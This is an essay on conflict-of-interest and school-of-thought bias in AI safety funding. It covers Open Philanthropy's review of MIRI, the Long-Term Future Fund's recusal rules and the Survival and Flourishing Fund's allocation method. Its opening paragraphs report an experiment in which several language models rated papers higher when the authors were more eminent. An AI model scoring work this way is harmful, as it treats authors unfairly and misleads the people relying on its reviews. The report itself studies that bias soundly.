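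Four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, gave higher ratings when the author was more eminent, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Claude Opus 5 raised its ratings by 0.5 points. The average effect is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues report both 0.32 and 0.18 points for what appears to be the same version of the test. But the direction was the same when they showed the models the full paper and when they changed the instructions.

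An AI model has no career or friends to benefit, so it would pass any conflict-of-interest check. The experiment therefore shows that a reviewer can favour some authors without a personal stake, though not that human reviewers do so for the same reason. The models may have learned deference from human writing, and the author description was far more prominent than it would be in a real submission.

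The result also matters because conferences have begun to consider AI reviewers. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers could use an approved language model for some papers but not others. Rao and colleagues found that 56% of conference participants opposed official AI-written reviews. A conference short of specialists could replace a recused reviewer with a model, which would remove the tie bonus without assigning the paper to someone who knows nothing about the topic. The conference would need to hide the authors' names from the model, and even then the model could favour a school's methods.

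A version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment could test for a school bonus by describing the authors as members of a particular school while leaving the paper unchanged. Any change in the ratings would come from the label alone. Even without such a change, the models might still favour the methods that are most common in their training data. Several copies of one model would share this bias, so adding copies to a panel would not average it out.

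## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2017

Conference data cannot yet show how the schools of AI safety treat one another's work, but Open Philanthropy has published much of a grant review in which one school assessed another's. Open Philanthropy, then run jointly by staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, specialised in agent foundations, while the funder's four technical advisers mostly favoured machine-learning approaches. The adviser with the clearest tie to MIRI was also the most optimistic about its work, so recusing that adviser would probably have made the panel harsher.

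### Why the work was hard to judge

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Open Philanthropy found this research hard to assess because MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, often on problems in no established subfield, so few people clearly had the right background to judge it.

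Open Philanthropy decided to have specialists review individual papers. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to show what an additional researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have worked on.

The reflection paper was about software that reasons about its own proofs. The other four papers dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that would take too long to work out. Someone who has not computed a very distant digit of pi should think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. But standard probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of pi.

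The coherence paper gave a method for assigning probabilities consistent with logical relationships, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The delays paper gave a method that learns from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared so far. Of the remaining two results, one was an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors". The other was logical induction, a new method that combined the advantages of the coherence and delays papers but that MIRI had not yet written up.

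### Separate questions for outsiders and advisers

The funder recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), by MIRI's executive director, reproduced the funder's plan for dividing the work. The outside reviewers would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results improved understanding of reasoning with limited computation. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much such results would reduce the risk from AI. NIH also scores rigour and importance separately, but the same reviewers give both scores.

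The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outsiders reviewed each of the four written papers. MIRI had asked the funder to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after seeing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The advisers and the funder's staff then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

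### What the reviewers concluded

Overall, both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The reflection paper was an exception. Reviewers agreed that it was good but disagreed about how promising it was as safety research. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer called the results an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected advanced AI to rely more on rules of thumb than on formal proofs. Another adviser considered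 it about as promising as other AI safety research.

Reviewers liked the other two published papers less. One outside reviewer of the coherence paper pointed out that its method was extremely slow, and questioned whether it had the right properties for real decision-makers. The reviewer disclosed that they were working on a related topic that they found more interesting. This preference looks like a matter of taste, though the objection about speed does not depend on it.

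The outside specialists were harshest about the delays paper, but they differed a good deal even on this narrow technical question. One found problems in the main proof, which they suspected could be fixed, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student would need only a day or two. One listed similar research and said MIRI should have used its framework, while the other thought the problem was too new for the paper to build on earlier work.

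The advisers' comments also show their school of thought. One adviser who reviewed the coherence paper cited a fix for overconfidence in a popular machine-learning algorithm as an example of good research in the area. Another adviser, asked who might make better progress than the delays paper had, listed mostly work by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four advisers, and warned that the list was "very biased". These preferences may have been well founded, but a reviewer who expected present methods to lead to dangerous AI would naturally favour research on those methods.

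The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems on MIRI's research agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years. But Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

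### Why the funder still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million.

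Open Philanthropy gave anything at all partly because it might have misjudged the research. Christiano had thought about the relevant problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because of a deeper understanding of those problems. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because MIRI was unlikely to get much money from traditional sources. Open Philanthropy also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and thought MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda might turn out better.

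Other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI systems the right goals as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. The funder also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

### Ties between the funder and MIRI

Open Philanthropy disclosed several connections with MIRI in its account of the grant. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and those conversations had helped persuade them to make AI risk a focus area. MIRI had also given substantial early support to two organisations that Open Philanthropy backed, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most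 good, and thought that MIRI shared its values. It expected to ask for more of MIRI's time in future, and it let MIRI's staff review the account before publication.

Most of these ties would probably have made the funder more generous, but another connection could have worked against MIRI. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) noted that all four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda based on machine learning, and that the funder wanted to support related work. The advisers were therefore judging a rival to an agenda they had helped to write, and both could attract money from the same funder.

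### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Soares predicted how they would turn out. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what they wrote.

| Paper | Predicted chance of a "good" outside review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection paper | 10% | One review, favourable |
| Coherence paper | 20% | Two reviews, both unimpressed |
| Delays paper | 8% | Two reviews, both negative |
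| Optimal predictors draft | 25% | Reviews unpublished, described as very mixed |

He was mostly right, but the best-received paper did better than he had predicted. He had also expected no serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found gaps in the delays paper's proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

MIRI accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable but not the overall verdict. Soares agreed that neither the coherence paper nor the delays paper was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in them because the simplest ways of achieving the two papers' goals conflicted, and attempts to resolve this conflict had led to logical induction. Reviewers who received one paper at a time could easily miss this connection. MIRI suggested that either it had explained the work badly or the importance of the results was hard to assess from the papers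 alone.

Soares was later surprised by how much weight the funder gave to the advisers' reviews of these papers. He had warned that the papers contained little evidence about the quality of MIRI's work, and thought the advisers would need to discuss the technical details with MIRI to see why the results mattered. He said the funder took the warning to apply only to the outside reviews. The funder had also declined to review a game theory paper because the paper did not meet the funder's other criteria, though Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review.

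Soares acknowledged that some of this was MIRI's own fault. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of MIRI's views that revealed many misunderstandings. Soares thought he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's ideas back to him much earlier. The misunderstandings support MIRI's claim that its work was hard to communicate, but they do not show that the work was good, because a weak research programme could be just as hard to explain.

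### Dewey's reasons for doubt

The funder had published only its general conclusions about the agenda. Dewey gave a fuller explanation in 2017, speaking personally and expecting to be wrong about some of it. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that a badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe, and that developers should be very worried if they could not explain why a system would behave safely. They disagreed mainly about whether MIRI's kind of theory would provide that explanation.

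Dewey's first doubt was whether the theory would apply. MIRI wanted to state a complete set of principles for good reasoning, but Dewey knew of no case where such principles had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. The best-known theories of this kind described idealised reasoners that no computer could run. Soares replied that probability theory and the work of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon had shaped computing by helping researchers see which tools suited a problem. These are good examples of useful theory, but they do not show that logical uncertainty will be as useful.

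Dewey also thought that a promising agenda would have won more advocates among AI researchers. MIRI's isolation from academia could explain some of their indifference, but they weren't ignoring the institute altogether, since they had taken an interest in other topics it promoted, such as how to design an AI that lets people correct it. As a counterexample, Dewey cited MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, which seemed to Dewey a significant advance that most philosophers had overlooked.

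The third reason for doubt was that Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach based heavily on Christiano's work. If that succeeded, developers would have little need for MIRI's theory. Dewey gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help developers if there were little other alignment research, and about 10% after accounting for the alternatives.

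Dewey still wanted somebody to pursue the agenda, since few other funders would support it and a 10% chance of being very helpful is worth something. But these doubts were connected. The advisers' opinion was Dewey's biggest single piece of evidence that the agenda lacked advocates, and one adviser had developed the favoured alternative. If the advisers shared a mistaken view of how AI would develop, several of the reasons for doubt would be weaker.

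### One outside review and a much larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the previous annual amount and close to the $1.5 million it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gave two main reasons for increasing the grant sooner than expected. The funder had made more AI safety grants in the meantime, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both within machine learning and by at least one of the funder's close advisers. The funder had not previously found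 anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

Open Philanthropy did not name this reviewer or mention whether they had any tie to MIRI. It said that it would not usually make such a grant based on one review alone, and that the review mattered because of MIRI's other strengths. It was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' views. But the review made it more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and it listed no other new evidence about the research among its main reasons for the grant.

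Relying so much on one person's enthusiastic review, after a dozen reviewers had produced a lukewarm verdict, can make sense if experts are usually unimpressed by this kind of work even when it is good. An enthusiastic review is then much more informative than a negative one. Suppose reviewers are enthusiastic about 20% of valuable work and 5% of worthless work. Someone who thought the work equally likely to be valuable or worthless should lower the chance that it is valuable only to 46% after a negative review, but raise it to 80% after an enthusiastic one.

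These figures are invented, and they assume that the funder consulted only one reviewer. If it kept asking until somebody was enthusiastic, that enthusiasm would be weaker evidence, because with ten independent reviewers there would be a 40% chance that at least one was enthusiastic about worthless work. However, the new reviewer was judging logical induction, which MIRI considered more significant than the earlier papers and which no outsider had reviewed in 2016.

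The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher, so shared training in agent foundations is unlikely to explain the praise. But the funder's confidence in MIRI rose only when someone respected in the larger school, machine learning, vouched for it. A small school held to this standard can lose funding because no prominent outsider has taken the time to understand it.

### Whom a strict recusal rule would have removed

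Christiano is the clearest case. Soares cites a 2015 paper that Christiano wrote with two MIRI researchers, Fallenstein and Taylor. Three of the four written papers under review had Fallenstein or Taylor as an author. Choosing recent papers may have kept Christiano's own work out of the review, but Christiano still had to judge work by recent co-authors. The NeurIPS rule would have excluded Christiano from reviewing those three papers, and a rule like NIH's, applied to the whole institute, could have excluded Christiano from the entire decision.

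Dewey had also worked with MIRI before, though it is unclear whether that work was recent or close enough to count as a conflict. If a rule had removed both of them, nobody would have been left to review logical induction, and the funder would have lost Dewey's 100 hours of study. Neither tie seems to have prevented criticism. Dewey ended up sceptical, and one adviser cited an argument of Christiano's when doubting that the reflection paper addressed a real obstacle.

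If Christiano had not taken part, the outsiders would probably have reached the same verdict on technical quality, unless some of them had ties that their anonymity conceals. The advisers would probably have thought less of the agenda. Open Philanthropy cited Christiano's relative optimism as a reason to doubt its own assessment, so the grant might have been smaller without him. It would probably still have made a grant, because the decision-makers also wanted to reward MIRI's early work.

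We can't tell how much of Christiano's optimism was due to favouritism. He had worked with MIRI, which might have made him more generous to former collaborators but would also have helped him understand the work better. The funder thought the second explanation was more likely. In either case, recusing him would have removed a favourable adviser and left three whose own research was closer to the mainstream.

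A rule against judging rivals might have removed all four advisers, because they had all helped to write a competing agenda. The outsiders had been asked only about technical quality, so the funder's own staff would then have had to judge how much the research could reduce the risk from AI. The funder could instead have added an agent-foundations researcher from outside MIRI, if it could find one with no close ties, and asked that person to discuss the agenda with the advisers.

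### Bias or sound judgement

Researchers from one school of thought may have a low opinion of a rival agenda because the agenda is poor. Reviewers are supposed to reject unpromising ideas, and adding people who are wrong does not make a panel more accurate. If the advisers understood AI better than MIRI did, their apparent favouritism towards machine learning was good judgement, and a mixed panel would have wasted money.

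Considerable evidence supports this view. Most of the outside reviewers were also unimpressed, although as far as anyone can tell they had not been chosen from the advisers' circle of AI safety researchers. They gave specific reasons, many of which MIRI accepted, and praised the reflection paper where they thought it deserved it. Dewey found that the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, which would be surprising if they had dismissed the work without serious consideration.

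However, this evidence mostly concerns technical quality. The outsiders did not assess whether the agenda would reduce the risk from AI, and the advisers' judgement about that depended on what future AI systems would be like and how hard they would be to control. Checking a proof could not settle either of the two questions that Soares thought caused most of the disagreement: how dangerous it would be to build advanced AI without understanding its reasoning in principle, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

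A panel of agent-foundations researchers might have marked down machine-learning safety work just as confidently. Each panel would have seemed unanimous, but they could not both be right about which agenda deserved priority. The funder therefore had reason to be less confident than the advisers' agreement suggested, though the advisers may still have been right.

Later events support part of the advisers' view. The most capable AI systems have come from deep learning and do not work like the theorem-proving agents in MIRI's papers. But this does not settle whether developers can make such systems safe without the kind of understanding that MIRI wanted. Given this uncertainty, it was sensible for the funder in 2016 to accept its reviewers' verdict as the best available but pay for some of the research in case they were wrong.

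Open Philanthropy may not have applied the same caution to its advisers' own school of research. In 2017 it also made a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked, and a critic noted that it did not seem to have brought in agent-foundations researchers to assess that grant. If so, sceptics from a rival school reviewed MIRI's proposal but not OpenAI's.

### Later grants and changes of course

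Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further grant to MIRI of $2.65 million over two years. The funder saw the advantages and drawbacks much as before, but a committee now set the amount by combining its members' judgements. A $7.7 million grant in 2020 brought the total for general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

MIRI has since prioritized public communication and policy over technical research because its leaders doubt that alignment research can succeed in time. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has put much of its technical safety funding into experiments on current AI models.

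## Two AI safety funds: one that preferred disclosure and one that divides the decision

Open Philanthropy let Christiano advise on MIRI in 2016 and disclosed the tie when it published its reasons for the grant. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller AI safety funder, considered making this its usual practice, letting managers vote despite most ties if they disclosed them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recuses evaluators who have conflicts, but it also gives each evaluator a separate share of the money to direct, so an applicant may need only one supporter without a conflict.

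### The draft rules of 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and gave donors' money mainly to small projects, many run by one person. Its managers worked for it part-time and spent most of their time on the kinds of work it supported. They were therefore well informed, but they also knew many of the applicants. At first they handled this informally. A manager would note a tie to an applicant in a shared spreadsheet, and the others would decide whether that manager should withdraw from the vote.

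Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, proposed written rules and invited comments in *Request for Feedback* (2020). The managers expected to make many of their grants to people they had dealt with before, so they wanted few ties to require recusal and intended to compensate by disclosing the rest.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Close family | Recusal |
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended within the past year | Recusal |
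| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure |
| Sharing a home | Public disclosure |
| A partner or very close friend depends on the applicant for work or money | Public disclosure |
| Close friendship, or a significant joint project | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friendship | Neither |

The public disclosures applied only if the manager stayed in the vote and the fund made the grant. A joint project counted as significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours. A separate draft policy from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's host, required managers to recuse themselves from decisions about their own organisations, including any that had employed them in the past year.

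These rules were much looser than NIH's. Under the fund's draft, a manager could vote on a housemate or a current collaborator.

The draft went further than the NIH rule in one respect, by listing several circumstances that should make managers more inclined to disclose but did not require them to. One was that the manager saw the applicant as part of a group that the manager had been in conflict with or that had pursued opposing political goals. Another was that the applicant worked for a competitor of the manager's own project. The draft gave the two main US political parties as its example of opposing groups, but a manager could reasonably apply the clause to a rival school of AI safety.

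The clause covered a manager's hostility towards a rival school of thought but not sympathy for their own. The draft mentioned strong positive feelings only if they were unrelated to the applicant's work, and a preference for a school's methods is related to the work. A manager from agent foundations might therefore disclose an old quarrel with machine-learning researchers but would have no reason to disclose a high opinion of agent foundations.

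### The argument over recusal

Habryka thought recusal was a poor way to deal with conflicts in such a small fund. Usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicants. The managers could spend at most about an hour together on each grant, too little time for the informed manager to pass on everything they knew.

If that manager stepped aside, the others would have to either turn down a promising grant or rely on their colleague's assessment of it. If they relied on it, they would be voting mostly on their trust in the recused manager, although the decision would look independent. Habryka thought this would make the fund less accountable than if the conflicted manager voted openly.

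He also argued that recusal created bad incentives, because applicants would be worse off for having worked with a grantmaker and grantmakers would be worse off for getting to know the projects that most excited them. When the only strong supporters of a grant had a weak conflict, the managers sought more references and outside opinions but usually still counted their votes. Any manager could also veto a grant that seemed to result from a conflict.

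Several commenters thought the draft was too lax. Will Bradshaw wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. Ozzie Gooen suggested that the manager who dealt with an applicant need not make the decision, which would also spare friends the awkwardness of judging each other. Jonas Vollmer saw little downside to recusal, because the recused manager could still tell the others about the applicant, and the others would have to investigate more carefully.

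Habryka replied that recused people tended to stop arguing for a grant, and that he had not seen a group successfully draw out what they knew. He thought this might work in an organisation whose staff could spend hundreds of hours talking to one another, but not on a part-time committee.

The critics also disagreed about how much a recused manager should say. A commenter called Larks thought a conflict policy would achieve nothing if conflicted managers still effectively decided the outcome, and wanted the other managers to research the application themselves. The Swedish fellowship scores give some reason for this concern, since applicants with ties still received a bonus after recusal.

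A recused manager could still give the others facts they can check, such as what the applicant has finished and who else has worked with them, without recommending a grant. Another commenter on *Request for Feedback* suggested anonymous voting, or hiding the final discussion and votes from the recused manager. Either would make it easier to vote against a colleague's friend, but wouldn't help if nobody else understood the proposal.

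Habryka's argument from expertise is strongest for professional ties. In the calculation for medical grants, keeping an informed reviewer on a small panel was also better unless the bias was fairly large. But the draft would also have let managers vote on grants to housemates and former partners, and those ties could well produce a large bias without adding much scientific knowledge. Even if the fund needed collaborators' judgement, that was not a reason to let managers vote on grants to their housemates.

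### A later policy and a published recusal

The managers of EA Funds, which included the Long-Term Future Fund, later worked under a provisional internal policy that reversed both of the draft's main choices. Recusal became the default for close friendships, close working relationships and shared homes. Public disclosure became optional, and a manager could report a conflict to the fund's chair without saying what kind of relationship it was.

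Recused managers stayed out of both the discussion and the vote, and gave up access to the evaluation document so that their colleagues could write freely. They could still answer questions and give an opinion, much as an outside referee would. Vollmer had proposed something close to this.

The policy made an exception when recusal would leave nobody able to judge a proposal. The fund would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by a conflicted reviewer to no evaluation or a much worse one. The chair and the head of EA Funds would then discuss the case and consider further precautions. One of the policy's examples was a technical AI safety proposal from the housemate of the only person who understood the research area.

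For one of its April 2021 grants, the fund still had an informed evaluator after a manager recused himself. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research with Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI and was one of the fund's six managers that round. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion, although the 2020 draft would probably have required only disclosure.

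Another manager, Adam Gleave, wrote the assessment. He had read Shimi's literature review on what it means for an AI system to have goals, and thought it an excellent introduction. He said he was unfamiliar with Shimi's earlier field, distributed computing, and noted that the earlier work had only six citations. His assessment was informed and raised specific doubts, which suggests that Habryka's difficulty did not arise for every grant. But Gleave could read Shimi's published work, while a newer applicant might have had little to show except a collaborator's recommendation.

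The tie still affected the decision. Gleave was optimistic partly because Hubinger spent about an hour a week mentoring Shimi, which would provide accountability and an independent perspective. This may well have been a good reason, because independent researchers often lack supervision. It also shows that an applicant can benefit from knowing a manager even when that manager does not vote.

### What disclosure leaves in place

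In the simple model of a review score, disclosure leaves the tie bonus in place. Other people learn that there may be one, but they can correct for it only if they have some idea of its size. Fellow managers can look for more evidence before they vote. Donors find out only after the money has gone, though they can give less next time.

The draft's public disclosures also covered only grants that the fund made. If a manager rejected a good proposal because of a personal feud, donors would never learn of the conflict. This matters in a small field, where an applicant may have few other funders to try.

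Commenters worried that disclosure might deter applicants, since a grant could lead the fund to publish facts about their private lives. Some suggested that managers report ties confidentially to a board or an independent official, who could then require recusal or a second opinion. Habryka doubted that a board would have enough time to understand the cases. Confidential reports would protect privacy, but outsiders could not use them to check the fund's decisions.

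Open Philanthropy adopted a version of this approach. According to a summary on its website in 2025, staff who investigated grants updated a list of their relationships at least once a year. The list covered family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and sources of financial support that might overlap with their grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's legal team then chose a response to each serious conflict. The investigator might have to disclose the conflict to the other people approving the grant, hand the evaluation to an independent reviewer, or withdraw completely.

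The choice depended partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer was available. This makes sense for a single grant, but it makes recusal least likely in the smallest specialties, where personal ties are also most common. Using an independent reviewer is a useful compromise, because the fund can still draw on the investigator's knowledge while someone else checks the conclusion.

The disclosures went to colleagues, not to the public. Larks had argued in 2020 that this was more defensible for Open Philanthropy than for the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy donors who could ask to see private details, whereas the fund's donors depended on what it published.

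None of these policies would have revealed a shared school of thought. Open Philanthropy defined a conflict of interest as a conflict between a person's private interests and their official duties, and a scientific opinion is not a private interest in this sense. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2021 grants, four of the six managers gave the highest possible score to John Wentworth's proposal to test an empirical claim relevant to alignment. A donor could not tell from a complete list of the managers' personal ties whether they agreed because the proposal was excellent or because they had similar views about what alignment research should look like.

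A fund could also disclose each evaluator's main research area and view of the leading approaches. This information is less private than a past relationship, and researchers have often published it already. Disclosing it would show when everyone who judged a proposal came from the same school of thought, though it would not correct the scores.

### The fund's closure in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. Its managers wanted to spend their time on other work, and the unusual grants that most interested them often created legal difficulties for the fund's host. They did not give conflicts of interest as a reason.

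EA Funds started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, under new leadership. It was to receive about a quarter of the old fund's remaining money. Most of the rest was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. The managers did not set out conflict-of-interest rules for either successor when they announced the closure. They did address one obvious conflict, which was that Habryka managed the closing fund and had founded the platform receiving its money. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer, which would have been 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators.

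Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, an allocation procedure developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators in the S-Process do not vote on a common decision. Much of the money left by a fund that had struggled to replace conflicted voters was therefore to be allocated without such a vote.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds mainly for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The rounds from 2019 to 2024 listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $111 million, including $9.6 million that a related programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended in 2023.

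The evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. In the late-2021 round they did this by entering the value of the first dollar, the most money the applicant could usefully spend, and the shape of the curve between them. If the recommender left the curve straight, then:

value of the next dollar = value of the first dollar × (1 − money received so far ÷ most the applicant could usefully spend)

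An algorithm then takes turns on the recommenders' behalf (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). At each turn it gives a small amount of one recommender's money ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever applicant that person values most at the margin. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates until the last meeting. The funders decide how much money each recommender directs and can make final adjustments.

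Recommenders in the 2021 round declared their conflicts at the start, and the group voted on them. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the applicant and stayed out of the discussion except to answer questions about the applicant. Their share of the money went to other applicants, but other recommenders could still fund the applicant they were recused from.

### An example with three recommenders

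In this invented example, a theorist, an experimentalist and a policy specialist each direct $100,000. Three projects have applied, and each could use up to $200,000. The table shows how much each recommender values the first dollar given to each project.

| Recommender | Theory project | Experimental project | Policy project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Experimentalist | 0 | 8 | 5 |
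| Policy specialist | 0 | 6 | 9 |

To keep the arithmetic short, each turn allocates $50,000, which lowers the value of the next dollar to that project by a quarter of its starting value. The recommenders take turns in the order shown, and each first funds their favourite project. The theorist now values the next dollar at 6 for the theory project, 3 for the experimental project and 2.25 for the policy project, so the theorist funds the theory project again. The other two also fund their favourites again, and each project ends up with $100,000.

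If the theorist has a conflict with the theory project, the theorist's money goes to the other two projects and the theory project gets nothing. If the experimentalist had valued the theory project's first dollar at 5 instead of 0, the project would have received $50,000 despite the conflict. The last row of the next table shows what would happen if the fund averaged the three recommenders' values and always gave the next $50,000 to the project with the highest average.

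| Method | Theory project | Experimental project | Policy project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, nobody recused | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking turns, theorist recused from the theory project | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| The same recusal, but the experimentalist values the theory project at 5 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Averaging, nobody recused | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

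Taking turns protects the theory project from two recommenders who see no value in it, but recusal removes that protection when the project's only supporter has the conflict. In practice, other recommenders have often funded applicants when a colleague had a conflict. A small school of research is less likely to have a second supporter, so the number of recommenders who understand its work matters more than the size of the panel.

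The same feature helps a reviewer's friend. Suppose the theorist would honestly value the theory project at 3 but adds 5 because of a friendship that doesn't count as a conflict. Without the friendship, the project would have received $50,000, so the bonus doubles its grant. Averaging would cut the bonus to a third, and it would not affect the grants in this example.

### Recommenders with different outlooks

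In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added two groups of recommenders, the Fairness Track and the Freedom Track, to its Main Track. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* explains that some values that would benefit everyone are now supported mostly by the left or mostly by the right, so a consensus can leave them out. The fund wanted people who strongly held each value to evaluate the applications. This resembles the proposal to recruit journal reviewers from different clusters, but each group also gets money to direct without having to persuade the others.

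The Main Track had six recommenders in both 2024 and 2025, and the other tracks had three each. The amounts in the table come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The last column shows how much of each special track's money went to applicants that received nothing from the Main Track.

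| Track and year | Total | Largest recipients from that track | Share to applicants with no Main Track money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 2024 | $11.78 million | Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($1.51 million), Center for AI Safety ($1.05 million) | – |
| Fairness, 2024 | $2.26 million | AI Objectives Institute ($419,000), University of California, Berkeley ($365,000) | 93% |
| Freedom, 2024 | $3.29 million | Global Shield ($353,000), AI Futures Project ($352,000) | 55% |
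| Main, 2025 | $14.97 million | AI Futures Project ($1.53 million), SecureDNA ($1.42 million) | – |
| Fairness, 2025 | $1.80 million | Centre for the Governance of AI ($318,000), AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000) | 68% |
| Freedom, 2025 | $13.99 million | MIRI ($1.56 million), PIBBSS, a research group ($1.00 million) | 19% |

The 2024 Fairness Track seems to have changed who got funded. Nine applicants, including university groups at Berkeley and Brown, received 93% of its money and nothing from the other two tracks. Main Track recommenders may have given them nothing partly because the Fairness Track was already funding them, since each grant lowers the value of the next dollar to the same applicant. But this probably doesn't explain all nine cases.

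The tracks overlapped more in 2025, and the fund noted that recommenders had crossed track boundaries substantially, which made the separate totals less meaningful. Each track was estimated to direct $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom Track directed more than $12 million, while the Fairness Track directed less than $2 million, and its share of all recommended money dropped from 12% to 5%. So a group with its own recommenders can still receive a smaller share when the funder decides how to divide the money.

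Both rounds also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that used the average of everyone's values. It directed $1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025. This gave applicants with broad but moderate support a way to receive money.

The tracks are divided by values rather than by school of AI safety, and none is dedicated to agent foundations or interpretability. In 2025, two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network received $244,000 in total. Of this, $161,000 came from the Freedom Track, $43,000 from the Main Track and none from the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track's recommenders therefore helped this small school more than the other tracks' recommenders did, but the track's purpose does not guarantee that its next recommenders will do the same.

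MIRI's results are even more uneven. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it, the Main Track only $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender nothing. Recusal is probably not the main reason the Main Track figure was so small. Soares, who led MIRI during Open Philanthropy's review, was a Main Track recommender that year and presumably could not fund it, but the track gave MIRI nothing in 2024, when he was not among its named recommenders.

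The Freedom Track had recommended only $54,000 for MIRI in 2024. Both of its named recommenders, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served again in 2025, so a new recommender's enthusiasm can explain at most part of the increase. The 2025 round was much larger, and the algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted some of their money as a matching pledge. About 87% of MIRI's recommended money was such a pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if MIRI raised an equal amount from other donors. This condition partly protects against one evaluator's mistake, because an applicant must also convince people outside the fund.

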